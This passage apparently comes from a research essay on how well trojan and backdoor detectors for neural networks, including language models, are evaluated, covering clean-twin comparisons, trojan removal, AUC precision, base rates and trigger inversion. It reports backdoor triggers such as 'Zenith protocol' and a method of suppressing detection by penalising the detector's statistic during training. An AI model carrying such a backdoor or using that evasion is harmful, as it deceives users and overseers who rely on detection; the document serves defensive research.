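Khilar came close to this with a language-model backdoor triggered by "Zenith protocol". Khilar ranked all 49,152 word fragments in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned weight changes acted on them. "Protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a clean twin apparently trained on the same phrases with correct answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. Exposure to the phrase therefore accounted for most of the rise in rank, and a detector that looked for any unusually prominent phrase might flag the clean twin too. The ranks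 come from a handful of models and a simpler version of the statistic than the final one, but they show why clean models that never saw the trigger are a weak comparison group.

Khilar's backdoored models also trained for about 50% more steps than the clean ones, because the poisoned task had 12 examples per fact and the clean models had eight, for the same number of epochs. This imbalance can't explain why the method identifies the right word, but it could help a detector that only classifies models as clean or backdoored.

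Khilar also tested such a yes-or-no detector on clean models trained with other settings, a check that any team could easily copy. The threshold came from clean models trained with the same recipe. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the learning rate, two of them scored 5% to 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size cut the false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that run.

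### Twins from the same seed

In a matched pair, the clean and trojaned models share a seed, settings and number of training steps, so only the poisoned examples differ. The test is how often the detector scores the trojaned model higher. A detector that guessed would do so in half the pairs on average, and in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. A detector that measured only training length would do no better than guessing.

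Pairing also removes the noise caused by the seed. When Lelle moved from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the AUC of the same weight statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65, because the seed now affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. But three of the four clean adapters had the same seeds as the poisoned ones, and all of them had the same training settings. Comparing each poisoned adapter with its clean twin would show whether poisoning still shifted the statistic by a consistent amount. A buyer has no clean twin to compare, but an organizer could use the difference to learn what the detector measures.

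*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter version of this design. It starts from one trained network and makes two altered copies, one with a backdoor and one with random noise in its weights. Under the paper's assumptions, the noise leaves the network's function unchanged. A detector has to tell the two copies apart, and detecting that the weights were altered doesn't help because both copies were altered. The equivalent in the NeurIPS challenge would have been to give the clean networks a second stage of training on clean data.

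With language models, the ordinary training text also has to match between clean and backdoored models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) argues that the published results of several detection methods can't be compared, and runs them all on five backdoored versions of one model. Where the training data needed ordinary answers, a related model wrote them, because training on human reference answers would have changed the model's style in addition to adding the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the task to guess whether an adapter is poisoned, though their clean and poisoned adapters may have differed in their ordinary training data.

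### Removing the trojan

If a detector responds to the trojan's mechanism, disabling the mechanism should lower the detector's score. If the score stays high, the detector is probably responding to something else that training left behind. The removal procedure also changes the weights, so a fair test would apply it to clean models too.

In the few cases where researchers have tried something like this, the trace in the weights was separate from the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. One of Khilar's models lost its backdoor entirely during further training, yet the method still ranked a piece of the trigger first. In another test, restoring every weight that the method examines to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. Khilar concludes that the statistic detects a correlate of the trigger, not what makes it work.

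Lelle found a similar mismatch by running a poisoned adapter and replacing some of its internal signals with those of a clean one. The layers whose weights had grown most under poisoning did not have the most effect on the attack. Replacing the output of one type of layer, whose weights had grown by 1.9%, cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. For another type, whose weights had grown by 2.9%, the lowest rate was 10%.

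Such traces, like other by-products of poisoning, can still be useful until an attacker suppresses them. Khilar simulated this by adding the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty. The detection method then failed to identify the trigger in both designs tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

### How precise is an AUC?

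A detector that guesses will rarely score exactly 0.5. With n₁ trojaned and n₀ clean models, the standard error of its AUC is

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)]

About two-thirds of detectors that guess at random score within one standard error of 0.5. The last column below shows the result if a team submits 20 detectors that guess independently and reports only the best.

| Test models, half trojaned | Standard error at chance | Typical best of 20 guesses |
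|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

A score of 0.8 on 12 models may therefore be no evidence that a detector works. Real submissions overlap a lot, so choosing the best of them inflates the score less than choosing among independent ones would. Rerunning the chosen detector on a holdout set removes the inflation, as long as the team didn't also use holdout scores to choose it.

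Higher scores have smaller standard errors. With 144 models, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02 if its outputs follow bell curves. A gap of 0.01 between two leaderboard entries is therefore weak evidence that one is better, although testing both on the same models makes the comparison somewhat more precise than testing them on different models.

Choosing among many statistics has the same effect as choosing among many submissions. On a small Llama model, Lelle found four weight statistics with an AUC of 1.00, but tested only six adapters. Whatever the split between clean and poisoned adapters, a useless statistic will separate six of them perfectly, in one direction or the other, at least one time in ten. Lelle had 19 candidate statistics in the original experiment, so about two perfect scores would be unsurprising. The statistic that had worked perfectly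 on the original model had an AUC of only 0.56 on the Llama model.

If a shortcut cue runs through the whole population, a larger test set just gives a more precise measurement of the cue.

### What a flag means when trojans are rare

About half the models in a competition are trojaned, which is very unlikely to be true anywhere else. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones. If a share π of models is trojaned, the chance that a flagged model really is trojaned is

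0.9π / [0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)]

If a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones, then 90% of the models it flags in a half-trojaned set are trojaned. If only one model in 1,000 is trojaned, that share falls to 0.9%, because out of 100,000 models the detector flags 90 of the 100 trojaned ones and 9,990 clean ones.

A flagged model is still about nine times as likely to contain a trojan as it was before the flag, which might justify a slower and more expensive inspection. But for even half the flags to be right at the same 90% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or roughly one clean model in 1,100.

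TrojAI's test sets are too small to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.09%. Round 5's test set, among the largest, had 252 nominally clean models. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

AUC is also a poor measure of performance at low false-alarm rates, because it averages over all thresholds. If the scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half the trojans when its threshold allows 1% false alarms. Membership-inference researchers therefore now often report the share of members caught at 1% false alarms, as Das and colleagues do for half of their datasets. Trojan leaderboards could do the same for trojans, at least for rounds with a few hundred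 clean models.

### Is a recovered trigger better evidence?

A working trigger is better evidence than a probability, because anyone can test it. If a detector produces a small patch, the buyer can add it to new images and count how often the model gives the wrong answer. A classifier that had only learned to recognize a high learning rate could not produce such a patch. The test also doesn't depend on the organizers' labels, which were wrong for dozens of models in Round 5.

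Ordinary models also have exploitable weaknesses, which can be mistaken for trojans during trigger inversion. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that one inversion method, Unicorn, tends to flag every class as a backdoor target, even in models trained only on clean data. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans", or natural vulnerabilities if nobody has exploited them.

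Shortcut cues don't have to be patches. APL researchers trained a network to recognize types of facility in satellite images, then checked whether its errors depended on conditions such as cloud cover or time of day. For military facilities, the error rate differed by about 14 standard errors in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. They tried 288 time windows and reported the most extreme, but chance would rarely produce a difference above 4 standard errors, even across that many windows.

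To see whether such weaknesses could pass for planted triggers, APL attacked the traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11. For each model, it optimized patches of three sizes, on the sign or in the background, to make the model consistently confuse one class with another. Large background patches worked on nearly all models, clean or trojaned, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign are the fairest comparison because they are about the size of the planted triggers. These usually worked much less well, but on some trojaned models they succeeded more than 80% of the time.

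Many of those successful patches had recovered the planted trigger. When the patch started from a class that had a trigger, 73% of the highly successful patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger, and most looked like it. After the researchers excluded the recovered triggers, clean and trojaned models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Patches with random noise or an unfamiliar sign did much worse than optimized ones, so covering part of the sign did not explain the effect.

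APL concludes that natural weaknesses were not distorting the program's scores. That seems right for Round 11, but it was an easy case because only one of its 108 clean test models was misclassified as trojaned by at least half the teams, compared with 22 of 216 in Round 9. APL ran no such attack on Round 9's language models.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the trigger. In a population like Round 11's, a small patch that works almost every time is strong evidence of a trojan, but one that works 50% of the time could easily come from a clean model. It also helps to try the trigger on other models trained for the same task. If it fools them too, it more likely exploits a weakness in the task or the data than something an attacker put into one model.

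Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean data is a less dependable check. *Lie Detector* (2025) proposes calling the model backdoored if this lowers the trigger's success rate by more than 20%, on the theory that such training weakens implanted backdoors. But when Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored language models on clean data for one epoch, the average success rate fell only from 100% to 99%, so nearly all of them would have counted as clean by that criterion.

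The difference between a trojan and a natural weakness may not matter much to someone buying a model, since an attacker who finds either can use it. It matters a lot in a competition, because a detector that finds a reliable weakness in a clean model has found a real security problem, but the competition scores it as a false alarm.
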